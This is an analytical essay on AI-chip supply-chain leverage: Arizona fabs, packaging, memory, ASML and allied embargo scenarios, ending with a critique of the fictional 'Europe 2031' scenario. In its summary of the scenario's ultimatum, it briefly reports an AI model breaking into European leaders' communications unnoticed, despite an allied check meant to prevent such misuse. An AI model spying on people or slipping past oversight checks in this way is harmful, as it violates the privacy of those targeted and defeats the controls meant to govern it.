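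Japan's chipmaking materials are the closest match to Chinese rare earths, because they bring in relatively little money but chip plants can't run without them. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for three chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. This is good evidence that Japan can use such controls for political purposes, even against a neighbour that is also an American ally. But to reduce American supplies quickly, Japan would have to withhold materials from TSMC too, which would hurt TSMC's customers everywhere.

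The Netherlands could try to act faster by copying China's October rule and requiring a Dutch licence for chips made abroad with ASML's machines. This would cover nearly all advanced accelerators. TSMC would then have to choose between losing ASML's servicing and losing its American customers and equipment. Taiwan's government would probably press the company to side with the United States, because the island needs American weapons.

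Unlike China, all four allies depend on American protection, and Japan would also become more vulnerable to China if it quarrelled with Washington. CSIS reports that China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2026 to discourage Japan from supporting Taiwan. An embargo could put Japan under pressure from both powers at once.

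## American chip plants and American lithography

Output of advanced chips in the United States grows every year, but the country still cannot produce an AI accelerator from start to finish. TSMC's first plant in Arizona already makes processors for Nvidia, and a second should follow in 2027. Advanced packaging in Arizona is about two years away, and American production of high-bandwidth memory will probably take longer to matter. The new plants will make a Taiwanese embargo less effective, but they need ASML's machines and Japanese materials, so some of Taiwan's leverage will pass to the Netherlands, Germany and Japan.

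### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 as a $12 billion investment, and the plan has since grown to $265 billion. At the groundbreaking for the fifth plant on 4 December 2026, Trump said the total was now $365 billion, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick changed the figure in his own speech to match. TSMC said afterwards that it had not added to the plan since July, according to *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026).

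Both totals include plants that TSMC has not started to build. Only one of the ten planned chip plants is producing.

| Plant | Stage in December 2026 | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Producing | 4 nanometres | Since late 2024 |
| Second | Built, installing machines | 3 nanometres | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | Under construction | 2 nanometres or newer | Probably late 2028 |
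| Fourth | Early construction | 2 nanometres or newer | Target of 2030 |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking on 4 December | 2 nanometres or newer | Target of 2030 |
| Sixth | Announced | 2 nanometres or newer | Target of 2030 |
| Seventh to tenth | Announced | 2 nanometres or newer | No date |
| First packaging plant | Early construction | – | Reportedly by 2028 |
| Second packaging plant | Announced | – | Reportedly by 2028 |

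The date for the second plant comes from TSMC's October earnings call, published in Chinese in 张's *台积电法说会*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third plant will start receiving machines in September 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) says a plant can then need up to a year to test its production lines and increase output, so late 2028 is a reasonable guess for the third plant. The 2030 and 2028 targets are from Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

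These dates could move in either direction. TSMC (2022) expected to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2026. The company later delayed production to 2028, then moved it up to 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). When an analyst asked about the timetable for the latest $100 billion, chief executive C.C. Wei said it would "depend on the market situation" (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

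TSMC's Arizona plants are slowly catching up with its plants in Taiwan. TSMC began 3-nanometre production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before it expects to do so in Arizona. For 2-nanometre chips, the gap should be about three years. The delay matters less for AI accelerators, which use older processes than phones do. The Arizona site can make the processors for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Nvidia designed their successor, Rubin, for a 3-nanometre process, so Arizona cannot make Rubin processors until the second plant opens.

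### How many accelerators Arizona could supply

TSMC says only that the Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. The number of chips it makes for Apple, its largest customer, gives a better idea of current output. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) puts that number at 100 million a year. If each chip measures about 100 square millimetres, a wafer yields nearly 600 good ones, so Apple uses roughly 14,000 wafers a month.

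Accelerators need few wafers. A Blackwell accelerator contains two processors of about 800 square millimetres each, and a wafer holds about 60 of them, enough for 30 accelerators before defects. If TSMC moved half of Apple's wafers to Blackwell, it could make processors for up to 2.5 million more accelerators a year. The first of these would take a few months to arrive, because a wafer spends about that long in the plant. But a government that could redirect phone production in an emergency would have more processors than it could package.

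### Intel and Samsung

Intel began making chips with its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in 2025. The US government has owned about a tenth of the company since August of that year. Intel mostly makes its own processors for laptops and servers. Before it could make the chips Nvidia now has made at TSMC, engineers would have to adapt each design to Intel's process and test it again, which usually takes more than a year. Intel's plants would therefore help little in a short embargo unless customers had prepared designs in advance.

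Samsung has built a plant in Taylor, Texas, where it planned to start production in 2026. Tesla agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung, including AI processors for its cars and robots. Neither company yet offers a ready replacement for the TSMC processors in most data-centre accelerators, but both could by 2030.

TSMC may also expand to Texas. Wei said in October that the company was assessing sites there and discussing Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk. 张 reports that TSMC would insist on running any plant it shared.

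### Forecasts of the American share

In May 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and Boston Consulting Group forecast that the American share of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips, meaning those made on processes below 10 nanometres, would rise from zero in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032. In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had set a goal of 20 percent by 2030. Her successor predicted 50 percent by January 2029, which is much less plausible because TSMC will probably have only three Arizona plants running by then.

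TSMC estimates that Arizona will have about 30 percent of its capacity, but only for 2-nanometre and newer chips, and only once it has finished all the plants it has announced. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) repeats this figure without a date. TSMC gave the same estimate in April 2025, when it planned six chip plants in Arizona rather than the current ten. Either its plans for Taiwan have grown just as fast or nobody has updated the number. TSMC is still expanding in Taiwan, where in October it planned to build 13 chip and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, some of them outside the United States.

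Even a 30 percent share could meet more than 30 percent of American demand, because American data centres receive about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power. If Arizona made the same mix of chips as Taiwan and sold all its accelerator processors to American buyers, it could supply about 42 percent of what they need (30 divided by 72).

### Packaging and memory

Most AI processors made in Arizona still have to leave the country before anyone can use them. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post, says that the wafers go to Taiwan for cutting, testing and packaging. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) supports this, reporting that TSMC only started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in spring 2026.

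Taiwan's packaging capacity is growing too. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes a former sugarcane town of about 40,000 people that is becoming one of the world's largest packaging centres. Two plants in Arizona may therefore handle only a small part of TSMC's packaging.

The United States has other possible packaging suppliers. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona and planned to start production in 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, using small silicon bridges to connect chips. TSMC welcomes this competition because packaging is still scarce and customers who package elsewhere can buy more TSMC wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Intel may be the quickest option for packaging Arizona-made processors in the United States, although customers would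 have to redesign the package around its method.

Memory would be harder for the United States to supply from its own plants. Micron is American, but it has made its high-bandwidth memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments could block those exports. It is building plants in Idaho, where it expected the first output in 2027, and New York, where it expected production around 2030. SK Hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana from 2028, but the chips inside the stacks will come from South Korea, so the plant could not make the stacks if South Korea stopped sending them.

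On a rough estimate, this leaves the United States far from self-sufficient in high-bandwidth memory. If Micron makes a fifth of the world's supply in 2030, half of it in the United States, its American plants will produce 10 percent of the world total. That would meet about 14 percent of American demand if American buyers still need 72 percent of world supply.

### An embargo now and around 2030

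The stage that would limit American supply in an embargo depends on which allies take part. If Taiwan acted alone, American companies could still buy Korean memory and might send some Arizona wafers to packaging plants in South Korea or Malaysia. The table assumes that American computing capacity normally grows 2.6-fold a year. Its supply shares are illustrative, except for the last two, which come from the calculations above.

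| When | What allies withhold | Limiting stage | Share of normal supply left | Compute after one year, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Everything from Taiwan | Packaging | 5% | 42% |
| Now | The same, plus memory from South Korea and Japan | Packaging and memory | 0% | 38% |
| About 2030 | Everything from Taiwan | Packaging | 20% | 51% |
| About 2030 | The same, plus memory from South Korea and Japan | Memory | 14% | 47% |
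| After TSMC finishes all its announced plants | Everything from Taiwan, if packaging and memory have caught up | Fabrication | 42% | 64% |

By these estimates, Taiwan would still have considerable power over American AI companies in 2030. The new chip plants alone would change little, because packaging would limit their output. Washington could reduce its dependence faster by paying for packaging and memory than by adding an eleventh chip plant.

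Slower growth in American demand for compute would weaken an allied embargo even if the United States built no new chip plants. If American compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, a total halt in supplies would leave companies with 67 percent of their normal compute after a year (1 divided by 1.5), slightly more than they would have with a 42 percent domestic share at today's growth rate.

### How leverage moves to the toolmakers

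A chip plant in Arizona needs almost the same equipment as one in Taiwan. When TSMC celebrated the arrival of the first machines there in 2022, its list of suppliers included the Dutch companies ASML and ASM, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and three American companies.

The plants would need a modest number of EUV machines. A plant that processes 25,000 wafers a month and prints 20 layers of each with EUV needs six or seven machines, if each machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and works 70 percent of the time. Ten such plants would need about 65, close to what ASML now makes in a year. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of about $180 million for an ordinary EUV machine, so 65 would cost about $12 billion.

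Intel's progress would also increase this dependence. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that Intel has begun using High-NA EUV, ASML's newest and most precise type of machine, for a high-volume product. Only ASML makes these machines, which cost about $380 million each. TSMC does not plan to adopt High-NA until 2030.

A Dutch halt that covered only American plants would have little effect today. Once Arizona supplies a large share of American accelerators, such a halt could reduce American supply without affecting plants in Taiwan.

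The effect would build up slowly. Suppose domestic plants normally provide 42 percent of new American compute, and ASML stops servicing them and delivering new machines. This cuts their production by a quarter in the first year. In the second year, they make half their normal first-year output, when production would otherwise have grown with demand.

| Who withholds supplies | Compute after one year, as a share of normal | After two years |
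|---|---|---|
| Netherlands alone | 94% | 77% |
| Taiwan alone | 64% | 51% |
| Both | 58% | 27% |

The Netherlands gains the most leverage if Taiwan also restricts supply, or at least does not increase its own shipments to fill the gap. Acting alone, the Netherlands could cause real damage only in a dispute that lasted years, which would give Washington plenty of time to retaliate.

Japan might be able to act faster. Japanese companies supply most EUV photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the machines that coat wafers with it and develop the pattern. Two or three companies, including Japan's Hoya and AGC, make the blank plates for EUV masks, which carry the circuit pattern, and Lasertec dominates the market for tools that inspect those masks with EUV light. Photoresist deteriorates in storage, so American plants could not keep several years' supply. They could not switch suppliers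 quickly either. Gilli and colleagues explain that a new resist must work with the rest of the process and not release molecules that contaminate the lithography machine's mirrors, so plants must test it extensively before using it.

Japan could also target the United States more easily, by refusing export licences for materials bound for Arizona while still supplying Taiwan. However, TSMC might then try to send some of its own stock to Arizona.

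Germany's position is different because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML, not the chip plants. If Germany stopped those exports, ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone. Germany would help more by keeping ASML supplied during a dispute and refusing to send replacement mirrors to American plants.

Taiwan would also keep some control over the Arizona plants. TSMC develops its processes mainly in Taiwan, and Wei says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high output now takes five to seven years. If Taiwan stopped providing technical help, the American plants could keep making their current chips but would struggle to introduce new ones.

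### Could Washington take over the plants?

One objection is that a president could seize any plant on American soil. He might not need to, because the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to put its orders ahead of others, so it could demand accelerators in place of phone chips. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, but a president who was using AI to escape the courts might ignore such a ruling.

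If the US government took over TSMC's American plants, it could probably keep them running for a few months. The machines, the masks and most of the staff would already be there, TSMC's manufacturing recipes would be on the site's computers, and the plants could finish the wafers already in production. Taiwan therefore could not count on these plants to join an embargo, even if TSMC's managers wanted to obey the Taiwanese government.

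Maintenance would be the difficult part. ASML has about 10,customer-support engineers who work in shifts inside its customers' plants, according to Gilli and colleagues. An engineer trains for close to a year, at centres in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine alone. One engineer felt a slight warp in a cooling hose that would have stopped the machine if it had burst. Even if Washington hired the engineers in Arizona, it would still need replacement mirrors from Germany.

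A government that seizes a technology may struggle to use it without the people who understand it. During the First World War, the US government confiscated German dye patents and licensed them to American companies. The companies still had trouble making many of the dyes, and DuPont later recruited German chemists to help. Seized chip plants would have an advantage because their American staff already run the equipment, but they would depend far more on a steady supply of foreign parts.

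Seizing the plants would also give TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which Washington wants to attract, good reason to stop sending new technology to the United States. A government planning to stay in power for years would have to weigh that loss against a few months of extra chips.

### xLight and the light source

The US government has begun to support American lithography. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up whose executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive. The company wants to replace only the light source in an EUV machine.

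ASML's present source hits drops of tin with a laser. xLight plans to use a free-electron laser, which accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them past a row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side and give off light. Its wavelength is

λ = (λᵤ / 2γ²)(1 + K²/2),

where λᵤ is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats, γ is the electrons' energy divided by their energy at rest, and K measures how strongly the magnets bend their path. With magnets that repeat every 3 centimetres and a K of 1, producing EUV light at 13.5 nanometres takes electrons of about 660 million electronvolts. An accelerator of that energy is normally tens of metres long, so it would stand outside the cleanroom and feed light to several lithography machines.

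The idea attracts engineers because, as the formula shows, more energetic electrons produce shorter wavelengths, which could print finer patterns. But the mirrors in today's machines reflect light of about 13.5 nanometres and would not work at much shorter wavelengths. Engineers would have to develop new mirrors and photoresists as well.

When it received the government's support, xLight hoped to have its first system working in 2028. Even if it succeeded, the United States would still need ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors. ASML already makes its light sources in San Diego, so the main foreign supplier that xLight could displace is Trumpf, which supplies their lasers.

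xLight could still strengthen Washington's position in a different way. If ASML came to depend on an American light source that the US government partly owned, Washington would have another part to withhold. ASML therefore has a reason to keep its own source in production even if the new one works better.

### Replacing the whole machine

Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, has a more ambitious plan. It raised $100 million in October 2025 to develop lithography that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator, and hoped to make chips in its own American plants by 2028. It had printed very small features in tests, but a chipmaker also has to print billions of them in the right place, day after day, with few defects and at low cost.

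ASML's history suggests that bringing a new lithography method into mass production takes much longer than three years. It shipped its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not start high-volume production with EUV until around 2019. Substrate may benefit from better computers and AI design tools, but its method would also need new masks, resists and inspection equipment. The mid-2030s would be an optimistic date for replacing EUV on a large scale.

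Canon's nanoimprint machines are already on sale, but stamp wear remains a problem. The method might become useful for memory sooner than for processors, because memory chips have spare cells that can replace defective ones. Even if Canon succeeds, the United States would still depend on an ally, although Canon bought much of the technology from a company in Texas and develops it there.

| Project | What it would replace | Progress so far | Earliest plausible large-scale use |
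|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | Light source | In development | Early 2030s |
| Substrate | ASML's machine | Laboratory tests | Mid-2030s |
| Canon's nanoimprint | EUV for some layers | Machines on sale, but stamps wear out | Around 2030 for memory, unclear for processors |
| China's EUV machine | ASML's machine in Chinese plants | Development units | Early to mid-2030s |

The dates in the last column are rough judgements, and any of these projects could fail.

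### What China's prototype shows

China has tried hardest to copy EUV. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers, using parts from older machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

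ORF Middle East, a think tank, sees the prototype as a sign that export controls can speed up a country's efforts to become self-reliant. It proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India jointly build a rival to ASML. Gilli and colleagues are more sceptical about how much a copy can achieve. They report that China planned to deliver five machines to chipmakers in 2026, but they still consider these development models. They add that China has not yet matched the immersion DUV machines of the late 2000s.

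Their main argument is that it is hard to make the parts work together. An EUV machine contains about 100,000 components, or roughly 700,000 counting the parts inside them, from about 5,000 suppliers. A laser that works perfectly by itself may still produce heat or vibration that pushes another part out of position. Engineers learn to manage such problems through years of testing and failure, and much of that knowledge never appears in a blueprint.

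An American project would start with major advantages over the Chinese one. ASML already does much of its work in the United States, and American plants have run EUV machines for years. Washington could also buy parts openly from most of the world. But if the project began because of an ASML embargo, German mirrors and Japanese resists might be unavailable too. A reasonable estimate is that it would take ten years to build an American machine that matched ASML's speed and reliability. AI could shorten the design work considerably, but workers would still have to polish mirrors, run machines for months and find out why they failed.

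### Why a threat speeds up replacement

A buyer has a reason to develop an alternative if the expected loss from a cut-off exceeds the cost of the alternative. Suppose losing ASML would cost the United States $500 billion and a replacement would cost $50 billion. If officials put the chance of a cut-off at 2 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the replacement looks like a waste of money. If a Dutch threat raises their estimate to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to $100 billion, twice what the replacement would cost.

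In his essay on European chokepoints, guywj compares this kind of leverage to a bee sting, because a country can lose it by using it. He adds that ASML improves its machines with data and advice from its leading customers. If ASML cut off Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants, it would lose some of that help and give Americans a reason to work with a competitor.

A country that threatens to cut off supplies could push the United States to replace them, and this risk is greater for some suppliers than for others. New packaging plants take two to four years to build, so a country that threatened to withhold packaging could lose its leverage within one presidential term. Replacing ASML might take ten years or more, and a Dutch threat would keep most of its force until then. But Washington has spent little on replacing ASML, so a threat could change American policy a lot. Taiwan has less to lose, because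 the United States fears a Chinese attack and is already building plants as fast as it can.

Staying quiet would therefore not preserve Taiwan's leverage, though it might preserve the Netherlands' for longer. An allied government could instead limit its threat to a few extreme acts, such as a president's refusal to leave office. American officials who considered those acts very unlikely would see less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on a replacement, but anyone planning such an act would still have to take the threat seriously.

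### The worry about American parts

Washington faces the same problem when it uses its export rules against allies. Foreign companies may "design out" American parts, as some of the former officials Dylan interviewed feared. This happened with satellites after the United States put commercial ones under its strict arms export rules in 1999. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, began selling a satellite that it said contained no American parts covered by those rules, and Chinese rockets could launch it. American manufacturers complained that they were losing customers, and Congress allowed looser rules in 2013. It also emerged that year that an American supplier had mislabelled some controlled parts, which had ended up in the satellites sold as free of them. Even a company that tries to avoid American technology may struggle to find all of it.

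ASML would find it much harder to remove American parts from its machines, and even a machine without them would probably still fall under the broadest American rules. The MATCH Act therefore gives ASML little immediate reward for removing them, but it gives European governments a reason to pay for a complete alternative over the long term.

Each side can weaken the other's leverage by investing at home, but the Americans are ahead. They are already building chip plants that would reduce the damage from a Taiwanese embargo, while no European project is close to replacing the American light sources that ASML uses.

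## The Europe 2031 scenario, in which Washington demands control of ASML

If the United States cannot soon replace ASML, it could try to take control of the company instead, as it does at the end of Europe 2031, a fictional scenario from June 2026. Daan Juijn, research director at the Brussels think tank Arq Foundation, wrote it with other AI researchers, policy experts and investors. The story covers real events up to mid-2026 and invented ones until March 2031. Its main character, Caroline, is a European Commission official who keeps warning that Europe has too little leverage. According to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), the plot owes much to advice from Anton Leicht, the Carnegie researcher who is sceptical of chip embargoes.

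The table lists the disputes that involve chips or AI access, with each side's AI computing power at the time in gigawatts.

| Date in the story | Event | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | The Netherlands stops ASML's remaining DUV exports to China | 79 | 8 |
| April 2029 | Washington rations access to American AI | 119 | 12 |
| May 2029 | The EU begins an examination that ends in a failed vote | 122 | 12 |
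| March 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML | 220 | 18 |

### The Dutch give in

By 2028 ASML makes 85 EUV machines a year, up from 60, but demand for AI chips has grown much faster. Washington worries that China will win a long race to build data centres because it adds electricity so quickly. Washington presses the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling and servicing immersion DUV machines in China.

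The Commission supports the Dutch, but several member states fear American retaliation. The Dutch then turn to Japan and South Korea. Both depend on American military help and have just had visits from senior American officials, and neither will join. Finally, Washington threatens to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Carrying out the threat would hurt American chip supplies too, but ASML cannot risk finding out whether Washington is bluffing. The Dutch give in and get nothing in return.

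Most of this part of the story is plausible. If the MATCH Act becomes law in December 2026, the Dutch could face the same choice in May 2027, a year earlier than in the story. The main difference from the story so far is that several European governments have openly backed the Dutch.

### Rationed AI and a failed vote

In April 2029 Washington starts to ration the use of frontier AI by country. Close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, are in Tier 1 and keep full commercial access. Hostile states such as China and Russia are in Tier 3 and get none. Most of Europe is in Tier 2, a group of about 100 countries that together may buy at most 25 percent of what any American provider sells. European customers alone already buy almost that much, so sharing it with the rest of the group cuts their supply roughly in half.

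Losing these customers barely hurts the American companies because computing power is so scarce that they can sell it at home or use it for research. They privately ask the White House to soften the rule but say nothing in public.

The Commission examines the rule under the Anti-Coercion Instrument and concludes after four months that it is coercive. But retaliatory tariffs on American cloud services would make AI even more expensive for European companies, and the EU is already planning to exclude American providers from much of its public sector. Limiting ASML's exports and servicing for chip plants in Arizona would hurt Washington most, but it might provoke retaliation that Europe could not withstand.

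The vote fails. The Netherlands and Ireland oppose the countermeasures to protect relations with Washington. Poland and the Baltic states oppose them because they fear Russia, and Italy abstains. Under today's rules, these seven countries could not block the decision without another large country, such as Spain, because they have only about 28 percent of the EU's population.

The Dutch vote is easier to believe. Washington put the Netherlands in Tier 1, which gave the country with the most leverage little reason to use it.

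### The ultimatum

By 2031 southern Europe is in a debt crisis, and China is offering it loans and hinting at an interest in EUV technology. The White House decides to take direct control of ASML while it still can. The US vice president calls the Dutch, German and French leaders and proposes a Dutch-American holding company to own ASML. A joint board would run it, but Washington would have the deciding vote on how many machines ASML makes, who buys them and where the technology goes.

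In return, the United States would pay for new factories in America and give Europeans a share of its AI profits, at first perhaps €100 per person a year, or about €45 billion for the whole EU. When the three leaders decline, Washington publishes the offer and threatens to move the entire EU to Tier 3. China threatens to review its exports of rare earths and robots if the Dutch sign.

| Europe's choice | What it might gain | What it risks |
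|---|---|---|
| Accept the American offer | Access to AI, and cash payments | Losing its only leverage, and Chinese supplies |
| Side with China | Relief for southern Europe's debts | Giving China EUV, and severe American retaliation |
| Refuse both | Control of ASML, at least for a while | Losing American AI and Chinese supplies together, and perhaps the EU itself |

European leaders fly to Washington divided. The German and Polish leaders want the American deal, the Spanish leader prefers China, and the French president wants to refuse both. The American negotiators learn what each leader fears most from an AI model that has broken into the Europeans' communications. An allied check is supposed to prevent this kind of misuse, but the Europeans do not know it is happening. The scenario ends before they decide.

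### Who could hold out longer

In the scenario, Washington expects to last longer without ASML than Europe can last without frontier AI, because its Taiwanese partners have collected enough EUV machines and maintenance skills. Europe would also lose its AI access almost at once, while a halt in machine deliveries would take effect slowly.

Slower growth also helps Washington. In the scenario, American computing power grows 1.66-fold during 2028 but about 1.37-fold between early 2030 and early 2031. If allies stopped every new chip for a year, American companies would still have 73 percent of the capacity they would otherwise have had at the later growth rate, compared with 60 percent at the earlier one. These figures measure capacity by electricity use. The loss in performance would be somewhat larger, because newer chips do more work per watt.

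But Washington's reserve of machines is mostly in Taiwan, where American and Chinese ships now confront each other every week. The machines would also still need European parts. And if the race with China is so close that a single year matters greatly, as the characters believe, even a modest slowdown should frighten Washington, which would give Europe more bargaining power than its leaders use.

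### How Washington could take control

ASML is a Dutch company with shares traded in Amsterdam and New York, according to ASML's *2025 annual report corporate governance section*. A holding company could offer to buy out the shareholders, who include large American funds and might accept a high enough price. But a Dutch law in force since 2023 lets the government block foreign stakes in companies with sensitive technology. A foundation created to protect ASML can also take up enough new shares to hold about half the votes. Washington would therefore need the Dutch government's consent, which it has several ways to press for.

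US sanctions have changed who controls a foreign company before. In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian aluminium producer Rusal and its main owner, Oleg Deripaska. It lifted the sanctions on Rusal nine months later, after Deripaska had cut his stake in the parent company from about 70 to 45 percent and accepted a new board, half of it American or British. During those months aluminium prices jumped and the Treasury repeatedly postponed its deadlines. Sanctions on ASML would do far more damage to American industry, because aluminium buyers could turn to other producers, while chipmakers have no other supplier of EUV machines.

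Washington could also act against ASML's American subsidiaries. It could stop exports of light sources from San Diego, or Congress could order ASML to sell the factory, as it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner in 2024 to sell the app's American business. A sale would leave the United States with the light sources and Europe with the rest of the machine, so neither could build a complete one. Cancelling the Department of Energy's EUV licence would achieve little now that the original patents have expired.

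Export rules could keep ASML's machines out of China, but they could not give Washington votes on ASML's board. They also make the ultimatum less necessary than the White House in the story believes, because Washington could already stop ASML from supplying China with new EUV machines by withholding the light sources. The holding company would mainly give Washington influence over how many machines ASML builds and which customers get them first.

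The United States' most effective leverage would probably be the military protection it gives Europe. Washington would not have to threaten the Netherlands directly, because Poland and the Baltic states would urge the Dutch to sign as soon as they feared for their own security.

ASML might resist less than the Dutch government would. *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that chief executive Christophe Fouquet wanted Europe to make its own decisions, but also warned that its leading companies might leave without enough support. An American offer of money and new factories could appeal to ASML if its executives thought the company lacked support at home.

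### What Washington could not easily take

ASML has more than 40,000 employees, about half of them in the Netherlands. An American vote on the board could not stop engineers from resigning or secure the supply of mirrors for ASML's machines. ASML owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and Zeiss, which is wholly owned by a German foundation, owns the rest. Most of ASML's other suppliers are also in Europe, where governments could restrict their exports.

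The Dutch government could also keep some control after signing. EUV machines made in the Netherlands need Dutch export licences, so American directors could choose a customer and still be unable to deliver. To prevent that, Washington would have to make the government promise those licences as part of the deal.

Demanding a deciding vote is more realistic than demanding that ASML move to the United States, because the company's staff and suppliers could carry on as before. But Washington would probably settle for less than the scenario suggests. It could offer continued AI access in return for a veto over which customers ASML sells to, and so avoid a long fight over ownership.

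### A coalition with more computing power

Juijn and his co-authors do not think Europe can rely on ASML alone. EU governments have to agree before they can use it as shared leverage, and any serious threat to withhold its machines invites retaliation. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) therefore recommends a small coalition of the Netherlands, Germany and France with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The coalition could use its chips, computing power and skilled researchers to secure access to frontier AI or demand safer models. It could also mediate between the United States and China, which the *Summary* says might become its most important job.

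The 2029 rationing shows how Washington could divide such a group. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all have Tier 1 access, while Germany, France and probably Norway do not. The five with access would have to risk it to help the other three. Japan and South Korea had already refused to help the Dutch in 2028. The coalition would need firm commitments before a crisis, while each member still fears that it might be the next target.

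Europe 2031 also calls for Europe to host far more AI data centres. Its compute forecast sets a target of 15 percent of the world total by 2031, or about 56 gigawatts, compared with about 17.5 gigawatts on the current path. In the epilogue, Caroline recalls proposing special zones that would cut the time for permits from two years to three months. American companies would build many of the data centres because they could open them sooner.

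In the forecast, most of this extra capacity would otherwise be in the United States, whose share would fall by about 9 percentage points. Caroline thinks the risk of losing access to so much computing power would have deterred Washington. The data centres could also give Europe a milder option than cutting off ASML, since a government could restrict one of them for a week and then reopen it. But most of the new capacity would open only in 2030 or 2031, too late to prevent the rationing of 2029.

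### Whether American-owned data centres would help

Hosting American data centres could make Europe more dependent on the companies that own them. A European data centre would not have protected foreign users from the June 2026 order to Anthropic if the company still controlled the models. European police could seize the chips, but the owner might already have deleted the model weights.

Europe 2031 proposes letting American companies build data centres only on terms that guarantee Europe access to frontier AI and keep the centres under European jurisdiction. Such terms would help in a commercial dispute, but a company might break them under a direct order from the US government.

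Even without the models, Europe could use the chips to run its own, and American companies would have a strong reason to lobby against any policy that put their equipment at risk. At roughly $40 billion per gigawatt, the additional 38 gigawatts would be worth about $1.5 trillion. Hosting would therefore give Europe some leverage over American companies, but it would not replace a European supplier of capable models.

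### Whether ASML is really a liability

*Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the scenario undervalues ASML because it treats AI as a race. This framing makes only the leaders seem to matter, so it gives little weight to Europe's market, workforce and industry. It also treats ASML, which both rivals need, as something for Washington to seize rather than as Europe's strongest source of leverage.

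This criticism is right about the European market. In the story, Europe lacks leverage from its market only because American companies can sell all their computing power elsewhere. If supply caught up with demand, losing up to a quarter of their sales would hurt them badly.

The United States can put pressure on allies over a valuable asset even without a race to superintelligence. American officials have used tariffs to move TSMC's production to the United States and have spent years trying to control ASML's sales. Europe 2031 also does not present the race as desirable. In the epilogue, Caroline says she would have slowed AI down if she could, and that more leverage might have forced both powers to slow down or at least talk to each other.

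### How much weight a scenario can bear

*Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, a critical newsletter essay, sets out five assumptions behind the scenario's recommendations. AI must transform the economy within years, cheap shortcuts to the frontier must fail, and European models must stay far behind. Washington and Beijing must also ban open models, which anyone can download and run, and ASML must be Europe's only leverage. If each assumption had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

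The ban on open models matters most for the ultimatum, because the threat of Tier 3 would be much weaker if Europe could run good open models on its own chips.

*Europe 2031* presents its story as a kind of future plausible enough to take seriously, not as a prediction. Juijn told Science|Business that the aim was to "wake up the European continent". The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* describes a split between European experts who want to speed up AI development and others who fear that this would sacrifice safety and sovereignty. In a newsletter post also called *Europe 2031*, co-author Judith Dada admits that the work of deciding what meaningful leverage would require "has barely begun".

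Washington actually cut off foreign users in the month Europe 2031 was published, almost three years before the rationing in the story. But the cut-off ended within weeks, after talks with Anthropic. In the story, American AI companies object only in private and change nothing, so Europe 2031 may underestimate how much those companies can restrain their own government when it threatens their foreign sales.
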